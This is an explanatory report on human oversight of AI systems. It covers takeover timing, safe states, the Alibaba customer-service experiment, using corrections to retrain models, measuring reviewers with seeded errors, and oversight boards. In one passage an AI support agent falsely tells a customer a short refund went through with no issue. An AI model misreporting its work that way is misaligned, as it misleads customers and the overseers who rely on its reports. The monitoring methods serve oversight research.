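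People who do step in do so at different times. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared when participants supervising a robot remotely intervened with a preset point of failure. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. More experienced users waited until closer to the failure point because they knew the robot could sometimes recover on its own. Waiting avoids needless takeovers but leaves less time to act if the robot doesn't recover. When the deadline is known, as with the bearing, calculating the latest moment for an alert is safer than leaving the timing to the operator.

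The alert also takes time to absorb. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reviews research on drivers of automated cars, who were significantly slower to take the wheel when the request to take over came with an explanation. Drivers generally preferred to get the explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request 15 seconds before it. A control room could use the same order, though not necessarily the same timings. For example, it could first notify the operator that pump 14 is heating up and the AI is slowing it down, then ask the operator to take over if that fails. The operator can use the interval to finish or drop another task.

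### What the person needs to know

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) derives a takeover procedure for driverless vehicles from expert interviews. The vehicle notifies a remote operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle is safe. This order lets the operator study the scene without a deadline.

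The operator needs to know the current state of the equipment and have a record of what the AI has done. Someone who doesn't know that the AI has already restarted a pump twice may restart it a third time. A support agent who can't see that the AI promised delivery on Friday may promise a different day. The record should list what the AI tried, what happened as a result, what it told the customer and what is still unresolved. Ordinary software should compile this record, not the AI, as with the seal order.

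### Authority to settle the case

A worker who takes over a case from the AI needs the power to settle it, for example by issuing a refund, as well as an understanding of it. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has an AI agent that handles some of its customer service chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat in which a customer had paid 653 but got back only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker took over after three exchanges, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

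In a plant, several people often share this authority. In one simulated emergency in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), automatic temperature control fails in a heat-recovery section. The control-room operator adjusts the cooling water by hand. When that doesn't help, the operator calls the supervisor, who says the problem needs a field operator. The control-room operator keeps the reactor's temperature under control while the field operator works on site. A firm that has planned only the handover from the automatic system to the operator will lose time on the others, especially at night.

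Response time should be measured until someone takes the right action, because an operator can acknowledge an alarm within seconds and then do nothing about it for minutes. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which also used a simulated chemical plant, measured in one scenario how long operators took to set a nitrogen valve to the correct value, and separately counted how many alarms they acknowledged or silenced.

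The AI has to stop acting while a person handles the case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one blocks the others, except for their stop controls. The same rule suits a software agent. Once a worker has taken over an order, the AI should not send another message or complete a queued refund, but anyone should still be able to stop the process.

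Handing the case back should also be deliberate. Under the regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The experts interviewed about driverless vehicles had the operator keep watching for a while after handing back control. Somebody also has to deal with the cause, since an AI that misread a loose sensor will misread it again. In customer support, the last step is usually to close the case by telling the customer what will happen next and recording it where the AI will find it if the customer returns.

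### Machines that can stop

Machines have an advantage in a takeover because designers can often give them a safe state in which to wait. Under the machinery regulation, the stop control takes priority over the start controls, and the emergency stop has to work in every operating mode. Where machines work together, the stop must also apply to connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Losing power or the network must not create a hazard. Remote-controlled mobile machinery has to stop by itself if no confirming signal arrives within a set time, so it stops even if nobody notices that the connection has broken.

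Under the regulation, the remote supervisor of a self-driving mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is inactive.

Stopping a machine isn't always safe. A pump that cools a reactor may be more dangerous stopped than running at full speed, and the regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each piece of equipment, such as running at reduced speed, switching to a backup pump or holding the last good setting.

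Driverless cars show why remote staff need a vehicle that can wait. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on answers from seven American firms, gives average one-way delays between car and operator of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. At 50 km/h and 250 milliseconds each way, a car travels about seven metres before an answer can arrive, even if the operator responds instantly. Remote staff at these firms therefore generally advise the car rather than steer it. Several firms' cars pull over or otherwise reach a "minimal risk condition" if an answer doesn't come in time. All seven firms refused to disclose how often staff intervene.

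After a safe stop, someone still has to decide whether to restart. In January 2026 a car run by Waymo, one of the seven, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. Waymo told Markey's office the following month that its cars can reject advice from remote staff, but this one had followed it. The car had stopped in time and reached a person with authority, but the takeover failed because that person gave the wrong answer. In a factory, an operator who authorises a restart should have at least as much evidence as one who orders a stop.

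### A runaway ore train

A safe state must also last until a person has finished taking over. On 5 November 2018, one of the mining company BHP's loaded ore trains ran away in Western Australia an hour after its automatic brakes had stopped it. The system involved no AI, but investigators have documented the takeover and its timing in detail.

At about 03:39, the lead locomotive lost contact with a monitor at the end of the train, according to AMSJ's *BHP runaway train*. Rail Express' *Crew went to wrong train prior to BHP derailment* reports that this triggered an automatic emergency brake application. The driver got off to secure the ore cars with handbrakes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* explains that 60 minutes after the stop, the devices that controlled the brakes shut down and released the brakes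 on most of the cars. The driver had not yet secured enough cars, and at about 04:40 the train rolled away with nobody on board.

The driver alerted train control, and the automatic protection system applied the brakes several times without effect. Four minutes later, according to the ATSB's *Preliminary report released into runaway loaded ore train*, the driver of an empty train reported that the ground crew had mistakenly put handbrakes on the empty train. The loaded train reached 162 km/h. At about 05:20 the controllers set the track to send it through a crossover too fast, and about six minutes later it derailed at 144 km/h. The ATSB found that the derailment injured nobody but destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and two kilometres of track.

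The controllers acted about 40 minutes after the train began to roll, though the published times don't show how much of this they spent deciding. By then nobody could board the train, its brakes had failed, and the controllers had to choose between wrecking it and letting it run on. There had been a better chance to take over during the hour when the train stood still. The automatic stop worked, but it expired before people had made the train safe, and the crew that might have helped was at the wrong train. A fallback with a time limit needs a countdown that everyone involved can see, or a second brake that stays on by itself. The driver had also not put the brake handle in its emergency position, and BHP now requires spoken confirmation that the handle is in that position before a driver leaves the train.

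### Conversations can't be stopped in the same way

In a support chat, stopping the AI leaves the customer waiting, and they may take the silence as another failure. A worker who takes over can reverse a refund or cancel an order for a limited time, but cannot withdraw a wrong answer that the customer has read. The worker can only correct it or apologise, which may not be enough if the customer has already restarted a machine on the AI's advice.

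The closest option to a safe state is to block the AI's pending actions and tell the customer that a person is taking over and how long that will take. This prevents new damage, but the customer still has the earlier conversation in mind. Wang and colleagues mainly studied how much this matters in their experiment, the largest field test of such takeovers described here.

### The Alibaba experiment

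The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. It involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before it began. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to use the AI agent and 345 to a control group that handled every chat without it.

Only chats about standardised problems were eligible for the AI. In these chats, a language model identified the problem, questioned the customer and carried out a solution from Alibaba's standard procedures. A worker with the AI supervised these chats while handling all the ineligible ones. One monitoring program checked for frustration in the customer's words, and another checked for requests that had moved beyond the AI's abilities. Either could transfer the chat to the worker, who could also step in unprompted. The AI's messages reached customers without anyone's approval,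 so the workers were on the loop, although Wang and colleagues call this a human in the loop.

The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the launch, so that lasting differences between workers would not affect the comparison. A repeat contact is a case where the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Effect of the AI agent | All chats | Eligible for AI | Not eligible |
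|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Repeat contacts, in points | +0.3* | +2.3* | +0.2* |
| Customer rating | +0.055* | −0.412 | +0.091 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Eligible chats became faster, but customers liked them less. Repeat contacts did not change significantly, but this does not rule out an increase, because the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the results by hour instead of by day, repeat contacts in eligible chats rose by a significant 2.5 points.

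They then grouped 11,069 supervised chats by what had happened in them and matched each chat with a similar one that a control worker had handled from the start.

| What happened | Chats | Duration as published | Duration converted | Repeat contacts, in points | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4* | −0.007* |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
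| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2* | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6* | −0.858 |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The two duration columns differ because the published percentages are coefficients for the logarithm of duration. A coefficient b corresponds to a proportional change in duration of e^b − 1, which is close to b only when b is small. By the same conversion, the 16.8% reduction in the first table is about 15%.

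Workers took over 65% of these chats, even though Alibaba had selected this kind of problem as suitable for the AI. When the obstacle was technical, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them throughout, although it took longer. When the customer was already frustrated, the takeover went badly on every measure. Workers who stepped in before the software did had better results, but their customers were still less satisfied than the control group's.

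Ratings fell almost as much in chats that nobody took over as in emotional escalations, and there were four times as many of them. These chats are easy to overlook because the firm's monitoring detected no problems in them. Weighting the four rating changes by the number of chats gives an average drop of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. About two thirds of this drop comes from chats without a takeover and less than a fifth from emotional escalations. If earlier intervention had raised ratings in the emotional escalations to the level of chats in which workers stepped in first, the average would have improved by only about 0.03 points.

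Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings of unescalated chats to the AI's communication style, since these customers came back no more often than others. That is plausible, but the monitoring software may also have missed some unhappy customers. Someone would have to read the low-rated chats to find out.

### Late takeovers and reduced effort

Wang and colleagues attribute the failed emotional takeovers to late handovers and less effort from workers afterwards. The frustration monitor tended to react late in a chat. On average, workers handled 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, compared with 65% in technical ones and 60% when they had stepped in first. After an emotional takeover they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and replied about a second more slowly. A language model scored their messages as having fewer useful questions and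 less specific solutions, but about as much empathy. The researchers suggest that workers saw little hope of saving these chats and gave up, a pattern psychologists call learned helplessness.

There is good evidence that workers arrive late, but weaker evidence that they give up. Workers who arrive late handle a smaller share of the exchanges however hard they try, and they may have fewer questions left to ask. Nobody asked the workers what they were thinking, and the difference is modest, at one message in ten.

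Pay may also have mattered. Workers received a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus for ineligible chats, but the paper mentions only payment by volume for eligible ones. If the bonus didn't apply to eligible chats, workers lost no money by ending an angry customer's chat quickly. Pay alone can't explain why they did better with technical escalations, which carried the same pay, but an unpleasant chat with no bonus is an obvious place to save effort. In that case, the pay scheme would have prevented Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions from being met.

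### Better service outside the AI's remit

The gain in ineligible chats is small, but these chats make up about 94% of the total. Workers with the AI switched away from them slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one, out of an average of 213 seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI freed attention for the chats that needed a person. The quality bonus gave workers another reason to focus on those chats.

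Ineligible chats were so numerous that their gain of 0.091 points outweighed the loss of 0.412 in eligible ones. If both effects stayed the same, the overall effect would become negative once more than about 18% of chats were eligible. The effects would probably change, since an AI that handled more chats would also free more human attention, but a firm can't assume that the result of a small rollout will hold for a large one.

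### How far the causal claims hold

Because assignment was random, differences between the groups are very likely due to the whole arrangement of AI, monitoring software and supervising workers. But the experiment had no group in which the AI worked unsupervised, so it doesn't measure how much the takeovers themselves improved outcomes.

The comparison by type of escalation is weaker because the type depends on how a chat went, and Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began. The twelve characteristics they used include the kind of problem, the worker's past results, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. In an emotional escalation, the customer by definition became frustrated, but the matched chat began in a similar way and may have gone well.

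Suppose one chat in ten goes badly no matter who handles it, and customers rate those chats 2 and all others 4. Chats handled by people would average 3.8. If the AI's bad chats also got a 2, the matched comparison would show a drop of 1.8 points even though neither the AI nor the takeover had done any harm. The measured drop of 0.928 probably includes some of this effect, but the data don't show how much.

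For chats without an escalation, the bias should run the other way. They had gone smoothly enough to set off no alarm, so they should have received better ratings than a mixed group of chats. They were rated lower, which makes this finding more convincing, although they may have been faster partly because their problems were easy. The workers' own takeovers are the hardest to interpret, because workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked the ones they could still save.

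Customers rated only 17% of all chats, which adds some uncertainty to the results. The share was about 23% in the emotional group and its matches, perhaps because annoyed customers are more eager to leave a rating.

Alibaba could test the effect of timing better by making the frustration monitor more sensitive for a random half of the workers, then comparing all eligible chats between the two groups, whether or not anyone took them over. This would also show the downsides of earlier takeovers, because a more sensitive monitor will lead to interruptions in many chats that would have ended well and take up more of the workers' limited attention.

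The AI dates from May 2024, which is old by late-2026 standards, and fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for it. With a current model, humans would probably have to take over for technical reasons less often, and customers might like the AI's writing better. The difficulty of calming a customer who has already spent several minutes getting nowhere depends less on the model, so that finding may stay valid for longer.

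### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

In the experiment, every worker who had the AI held a mixed role, supervising some chats and handling others from start to finish. Wang and colleagues also consider leaving supervision to specialists, who could watch more closely and step in sooner. But specialists would spend their days dealing with customers the AI had already annoyed, and could gradually lose touch with ordinary cases. Mixed roles keep skills in use and allow the gain in ineligible chats, but workers take over later. The researchers recommend neither arrangement in general, and since they tested only mixed roles, the advantages of specialists remain a reasonable guess.

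A firm can also have staff specialise by type of case. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a remote staff of about 70 on duty at any time, including a separate team certified to deal with collisions and emergency services. A support desk for industrial equipment could similarly leave technical escalations to its mixed-role agents, who seem to handle them well, and send customers who are angry or whose production lines have stopped to a few senior people with authority over refunds and spare parts. This risks a second handover for the customers with the least patience left, so the AI would need to transfer them directly to the senior team.

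## Using corrections to improve the system and to test the reviewers

A worker who takes over a case from the AI usually fixes only that case. To prevent the same mistake next time, someone has to use the correction to change the system. Corrections are also a firm's most plentiful evidence about its reviewers, since each one records a disagreement between a person and a machine. For either use, the firm needs to know whether the correction was right.

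### From one correction to a lasting change

A useful record contains the data the AI received, its output and score, the model's version, the reviewer's verdict and the reason for it. Inspectors have little time for forms, so *Physical Annotation for Automated Optical Inspection* (2025) proposes a pointer that lets them mark a defect on the part itself, and the system stores the label during the normal inspection. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) recommends recording each adjustment planners make to a demand forecast, along with the reason, so that the firm can evaluate the adjustment later.

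Someone then has to decide who was right. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta does this for AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. An automated judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. The label stands if they agree; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

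A disagreement may come from a reviewer's mistake, an ambiguous guideline or a fault in the judge, and Meta corrects whichever is responsible. Luo and Gao also separate the agent's own failures from gaps in the information that the business supplied, because retraining can't provide missing information such as a delivery price. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which support staff can fill such gaps themselves. They update the chatbot's topics, log questions it couldn't resolve and track the subjects it doesn't cover.

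A factory has to sort its corrections in the same way. If reviewers repeatedly correct the model on one new kind of scratch, it needs more training examples of that scratch. If they really check the verdicts just below the confidence threshold and confirm nearly all of them, the threshold may be too high. When two inspectors disagree about the same scratch, the firm has to settle what counts as a defect, since retraining on their conflicting verdicts would only make the model inconsistent.

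### Active learning

Labelling takes people's time, so engineers want the labels that will improve the model most. In active learning, an algorithm selects cases for people to label, engineers retrain the model with those labels, and the cycle repeats. The simplest rule selects the cases where the model is least certain. Other rules select cases where several models give different predictions, or cases unlike those already labelled.

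*FuDU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules on images of nuclear fuel rods. The model started with 1,000 labelled images, then received 2,000 new ones in four batches. Of the new images, 295 showed a defect, such as a dent or scratch. The table gives the results, with image counts calculated from the published percentages. The score, out of 100, measures how well the final model finds and classifies defects.

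| Rule for choosing images | Images labelled | Defective images among them | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 320 | about 49 | 85.3 |
| Middling confidence | about 270 | about 187 | 88.7 |
| FuDU | about 308 | about 293 | 96.0 |
| Label everything | 2,000 | 295 | 96.4 |

The confidence rule selected images in which the model had marked a possible defect with a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8. It missed more than a third of the defective images, including those in which the model had marked nothing and so had given no confidence score. FuDU also measures how much the whole image differs from known examples of sound and defective rods, so it can select an unusual image even if the model has marked nothing in it.

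FuDU thus came within half a point of the result from full labelling with about 15% of the labels. But about 15% of the new images were defective, compared with 0.2% of the parts in the earlier inspection example, and experts had helped tune FuDU's rules for this kind of inspection. A rule that picks out 293 of 295 defective images would also detect defects very well by itself, which suggests that these images suited it unusually well.

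The saving can be far smaller. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues, 2022) used 3,518 images of logos printed on Philips shavers. Active learning reduced the labelling effort by only 3 to 4% at a confidence threshold of 95%. The two savings aren't directly comparable, because the fuel-rod study counts labels not needed for training, while the Philips study counts manual work saved without lowering the quality target.

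### Labels that mislead

If a firm labels only the cases that its routing rule sends to a person, the model can't learn from its confident mistakes. *Hard to See, Hard to Label* (Prasad, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in thin-film inspection, where tiny holes and voids look much like the background. A model trained on few examples of these defects confidently classifies them as background, so they get low priority for labelling. The labelled set fills up with conspicuous defects, and the next model is no better at detecting the subtle ones.

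Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank can learn whether an applicant repays only by giving them a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the right one. In the paper's example, every case the model learns from confirms its existing predictions.

Selective labels also distort tests of the model, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out for medical prognosis. In the earlier worked example, the AI was right in 82% of the 1,000 cases that went to reviewers, but in 97% of all 10,000. Engineers who tested only on reviewed cases would underrate it, and might replace it with a model that does better on those 1,000 cases and worse on the other 9,000. To avoid this, they can have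 people label a random 180 of the other 9,000 cases and count each one 50 times in the test.

When reviewers copy the AI, however, their approval turns its mistakes into training data. Suppose reviewers in the same example catch only 40% of the 180 wrong outputs and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones. The firm would store 108 of the AI's mistakes as confirmed answers, and retraining would train the next model to repeat them. Reviewers would agree with the AI in 91% of all the cases they reviewed, and a manager who mistook this figure for the AI's accuracy might lower the threshold and send even fewer cases to a person.

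Some systems can store the AI's verdicts as labels without human approval. The pipeline that Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues simulated can do this when the AI is confident, and they acknowledge that defects the model misses and never queries stay out of the reference data. Keeping the AI's verdicts, people's approvals and people's independent verdicts in separate fields lets engineers decide how much weight to give each.

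### Keeping the organisation in the loop

A person at a screen can reject a warning, but can't always change the rule that produced it or find time to investigate. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) therefore argues for keeping the organisation in the loop as well. Management has to give people time to question the AI's output, and must also prepare and encourage them to reject it. It also has to notice when people keep making the same correction, and make sure that other teams can understand an override.

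Herrmann draws on two cases of predictive maintenance. In the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, a new system produced many false warnings, and an operator had to inspect the machine on site for each one. To cope, operators collected warnings and decided which were urgent. In the customer service division of a pump manufacturer, conventional software raises an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit, and an AI looks for unusual readings that no rule covers.

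Herrmann uses interviews and group discussions to derive ten patterns for organising work around AI. Three of them deal directly with what happens to a correction. Herrmann rates organisational effort from 1 (zero or low) to 4 (very high) instead of giving monetary costs.

| Pattern | Who interprets an alert | Who changes the rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key users decide | The operator inspects the machine; a key user authorises any delay or reassignment of the work | Only the key users | No level given; a few people carry the load |
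| Improvement from below | The people who run, maintain and repair the machine | Operators, on trial; a team then decides whether to keep the change | Level 3 |
| AI findings become rules | Service technicians and data analysts together | The same team, by adding a rule to the conventional software | Level 3 |

Middle managers at the car manufacturer considered the key-user pattern partly because they feared that employees would adjust the system to give themselves less maintenance work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines and have too much to do. If operators make the changes themselves, the firm uses their knowledge of the machines, but managers may lose track of who decided what.

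In the bottom-up pattern, the team can test a change against past cases before making it permanent. This is sensible, but failures are rare, so there are few to test against. If a machine broke down six times last year and a new alarm limit would have caught all six, the limit could still miss up to 39% of future breakdowns, at 95% confidence. The team should therefore keep watching the machine closely for some time after relaxing a limit.

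At the pump manufacturer, data analysts work out which readings caused the AI's alert, and technicians judge whether those readings indicate a fault or something rare but harmless. If the team understands the cause, it can write a rule, and future alarms can show which rule triggered them. This takes extra work, but it gives the team a system it understands and controls. The AI still has to keep running because the rules cover only problems the team has already explained.

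People in the two firms discussed these patterns as options, and the interviews at the car manufacturer involved only four people. Herrmann argues convincingly that someone must be responsible for turning corrections into rules, but has no data on which pattern leaves fewer errors.

### Reasons for rejection at a wastewater plant

The pump technicians know how their judgements are used because they help to write the rules. In *Intelligent Process Control*, Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025) interviewed the two operators of a Finnish cardboard factory's wastewater plant, once before the factory introduced an AI that recommends chemical doses and again a few months afterwards. The operators can accept a recommendation, or reject it and type a short reason, but they weren't sure who saw these reasons, how often anyone checked them or how the service used them. They still wanted to contribute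 more, and suggested adding a free text field in an empty part of the screen.

The operators could contribute a good deal to improving the service. Its information became inaccurate when dirt collected on the measuring devices or the weather changed the temperature of the outdoor pools. A software update could leave it with incorrect network addresses. The service also assumed one standard process, so its recommendations were unreliable during the factory's regular planned changes. The operators had to discover this by noticing something odd and asking colleagues in other parts of the process. A model retrained on the operators' rejections could learn incorrect dosing unless the record also included the planned change.

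Even with a full record, it is hard to judge whether the operator was right to reject a recommended dose. The chemicals take time to work, and nobody can observe what the rejected dose would have done.

The operators used the service as a source of information, not as guidance on what to do. Their trust in it had grown, either because the service had improved or because they had got used to it. Two operators and a production engineer are too few to show how common these experiences are, but any firm can easily check whether someone reads the reasons its operators type in.

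### Two meanings of a low override rate

Many firms already record how often reviewers overrule the AI, but very different numbers of errors can remain at the same override rate. Suppose reviewers change 10 of 1,000 outputs, or 1%. If the AI made 10 errors, and reviewers corrected eight of them but also spoiled two correct outputs, four errors remain. If the AI made 50 errors and inattentive reviewers corrected 10, 40 remain.

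If q is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false overturn rate, then

override rate = f + (c − f) × q

A firm that knows c and f can solve this for q to find how accurate the AI is. But if c and f are equal, reviewers change right and wrong outputs at the same rate, and the override rate is the same however accurate the AI is.

Luo and Gao use the difference c − f, which they call the net detection rate, to test both people and automated judges. Meta's automated judge had been in use for over a year, and its individual components looked acceptable, when Meta first tested it against independent audits. Its net detection rate for failures of the agent's own abilities was −0.022, so it was no better than chance at finding them. Repeated audits and revisions raised the rate to 0.55, and people working with the judge reached 0.61.

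### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among the system's real outputs and count how many the reviewers correct. An inspection team can return a cracked casting to the line marked as if the AI had passed it, and a support desk can insert a draft reply with the wrong part number. Someone has to track every seeded error and remove any that the reviewers miss before it reaches a customer. American medical testing offers a precedent. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples or face sanctions.

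The number of seeded errors determines how precise the result is. For a catch rate p and a margin of error d at 95% confidence, a firm needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 seeded errors. A desk that reviews 1,000 cases a day and seeds 1% of them would take five working weeks to reach that number. The firm would need about 290 seeded errors in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of noticing that the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. It also has to measure the false overturn rate, and estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 outputs that it knows to be correct.

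The formula assumes that the seeded errors are independent and resemble real ones. Testing reviewers on twenty copies of the same crack reveals little about how well they catch other faults, and reviewers may learn to recognise artificial images. The mix of error types also affects the result. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of seeded errors and wrongly doubted 10% of correct outputs. They caught 51% of the seeded false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, so a test made up mainly of false positives would have overstated their overall detection rate.

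Seeding errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues mixed artificial defects into a simulated inspection stream to keep inspectors attentive, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. This may be a good reason to seed errors permanently, but if a firm seeds heavily for a month and then stops, the catch rate may fall again.

Errors that the firm inserts into the review queue test only the reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes inserting them across all of an AI's activity and counting the share that gets past every layer of monitoring and review. In the worked example, the routing rule sent reviewers 180 of 300 errors and they caught 80% of those, so the arrangement caught only 48% of all the errors.

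### Second reviews, audits and unreviewed cases

Seeded errors cover only mistakes that someone has thought of, so a firm also needs checks on real cases. In a blind second review, another person judges a case without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's verdict, and a third person settles disagreements. If the second reviewer finds 50 real errors and the first had caught 35 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are so hard to see that both reviewers miss them.

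A firm should be suspicious when its human reviewers and auditors agree completely. In the later weeks of Meta's audits, the reviewers no longer disagreed with the auditors on any measure. Luo and Gao call the reviewers' performance in those weeks "unmeasurable rather than perfect" and advise against reporting a detection rate for that period.

Random audits of cases that were not sent to a reviewer reveal errors that would otherwise be missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food benefits and illustrates the value of looking beyond the cases the AI flags. When the AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by checking only flagged cases, and 25 did so by combining these checks with ordinary review. When the AI flagged all the detectable errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review therefore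 helped more when the AI flagged fewer errors, although these results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

The error rate that auditors report needs to be corrected for their own mistakes. In the worked example, about 1.3% of unrouted cases were wrong. Auditors who catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs would report an error rate of about 2.8%, more than twice the true figure. The override formula corrects this by subtracting 2% from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.58, the difference between 60% and 2%.

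A firm can directly measure the effect of review by letting a random share of cases run without it for a period and comparing their final error rate with that of reviewed cases. None of the methods above measures this effect directly. In the worked example, 18% of the routed cases would be wrong without review and about 5% with it, and about 95 cases in each group would probably be enough to show the difference. After the upgrade described earlier, review at the old rates would raise errors from 1.8% to about 2.3%. Detecting that increase would take about 11,500 cases in each group, so a firm could keep a slightly harmful review step for years without noticing.

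Such a trial requires a reliable way to learn the correct answer afterwards, for example from a later test. It suits delivery dates and cosmetic scratches. For brake parts, the firm would have to hold back the unreviewed parts until it had tested them all.

### Trust and surveillance

These methods all also produce data about individual workers. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) reports that people labelled images less accurately over time, which it attributes to fatigue. It suggests using artificial images to check inspectors' attention, and a separate model that monitors inspectors to predict their fatigue and performance. A firm could use this data to offer inspectors breaks when they need them, but also to decide whose contracts to renew.

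Testing can improve reviewers' work. At Meta, tests every two weeks led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments. After investigations into poor results, the share of failures that reviewers found rose from 58% to 80% on one product. Luo and Gao present these improvements as recoveries from particular incidents, not as the results of a controlled trial, and they don't report how the reviewers felt about being tested.

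Reviewers who feel watched may also change their behaviour for the worse, as Almog's freelancers did when an evaluator could see how often they followed the AI. An inspector who expects a penalty for each missed seeded error has a reason to reject every doubtful part. Operators at the wastewater plant were willing to report the service's errors, but they might be less willing if their rejections counted towards a personal score.

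Individual scores are also much less precise than they look. If ten inspectors share 250 seeded errors, each sees 25, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The firm would need about 2,500 seeded errors to measure all ten inspectors to within 5 points, and a ranking based on fewer would mostly reflect luck. Reporting results by team, shift or type of fault is fairer and more accurate.

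Reviewers should know in advance that the firm seeds errors and what it will do with the results. Where there is a works council, its members will want to know too. The firm can still keep the timing secret. It can promptly show inspectors the errors they missed, while they still remember the part, and give managers only team-level figures.

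## What oversight boards do

Catch rates and audit results help only if someone can act on them. An inspector can reject a casting but can't withdraw the model that passed it, and the plant manager who could withdraw the model may have bought it. Some firms therefore have an oversight board, a standing group that reviews AI systems and policies rather than individual cases as they arise.

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) uses control theory to distinguish control from oversight. A control loop steers a process, oversight monitors that loop, and the same structure repeats at higher levels of an organisation. In an inspection service, the model and its reviewers control what ships, a quality manager monitors their error rates, and a board considers whether the arrangement still makes sense.

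### Four kinds of board

Boards differ most in who has to do what they decide.

| Kind | What comes in | What it can decide | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review committee | Proposals for new systems, incidents, audit results | Approve, demand changes or refuse, as far as management has delegated this | Project teams; senior management can overrule or disband it |
| External advisory board | The plans and policies the firm chooses to show it | Recommendations | Nobody, though members can publish their views or resign |
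| Independent board with binding powers | Appeals from outsiders, cases the firm refers | Whether a particular decision stands; recommendations on policy | The firm, by contract, for individual rulings only |
| Works council | The employer's plans for workplace technology, complaints from employees | Consent, refusal or conditions on matters the law lists | The employer, by law |

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives two examples of internal committees. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversees the lab's human rights policy and helped shape the release of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures.

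### Shneiderman's measures for teams, firms and industries

Shneiderman, whose two axes of automation and control appear at the start, also proposed in 2020 how organisations should govern human-centred AI systems. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) summarises the proposal as four levels: teams build reliable systems, organisations maintain a safety culture, external reviewers provide trustworthy certification across the industry, and governments regulate. Fifteen recommendations give the details, with regulation grouped under the industry level.

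| Level | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Team | Audit trails, sound software engineering, testing, checks for bias, interfaces that explain the output |
| Organisation | Commitment from leaders, hiring and training for safety, reports of failures and near misses, internal review boards, alignment with industry standards |
| Industry | Government regulation, external audits by accounting firms, insurance against AI failures, pressure from civil society, work by professional bodies |

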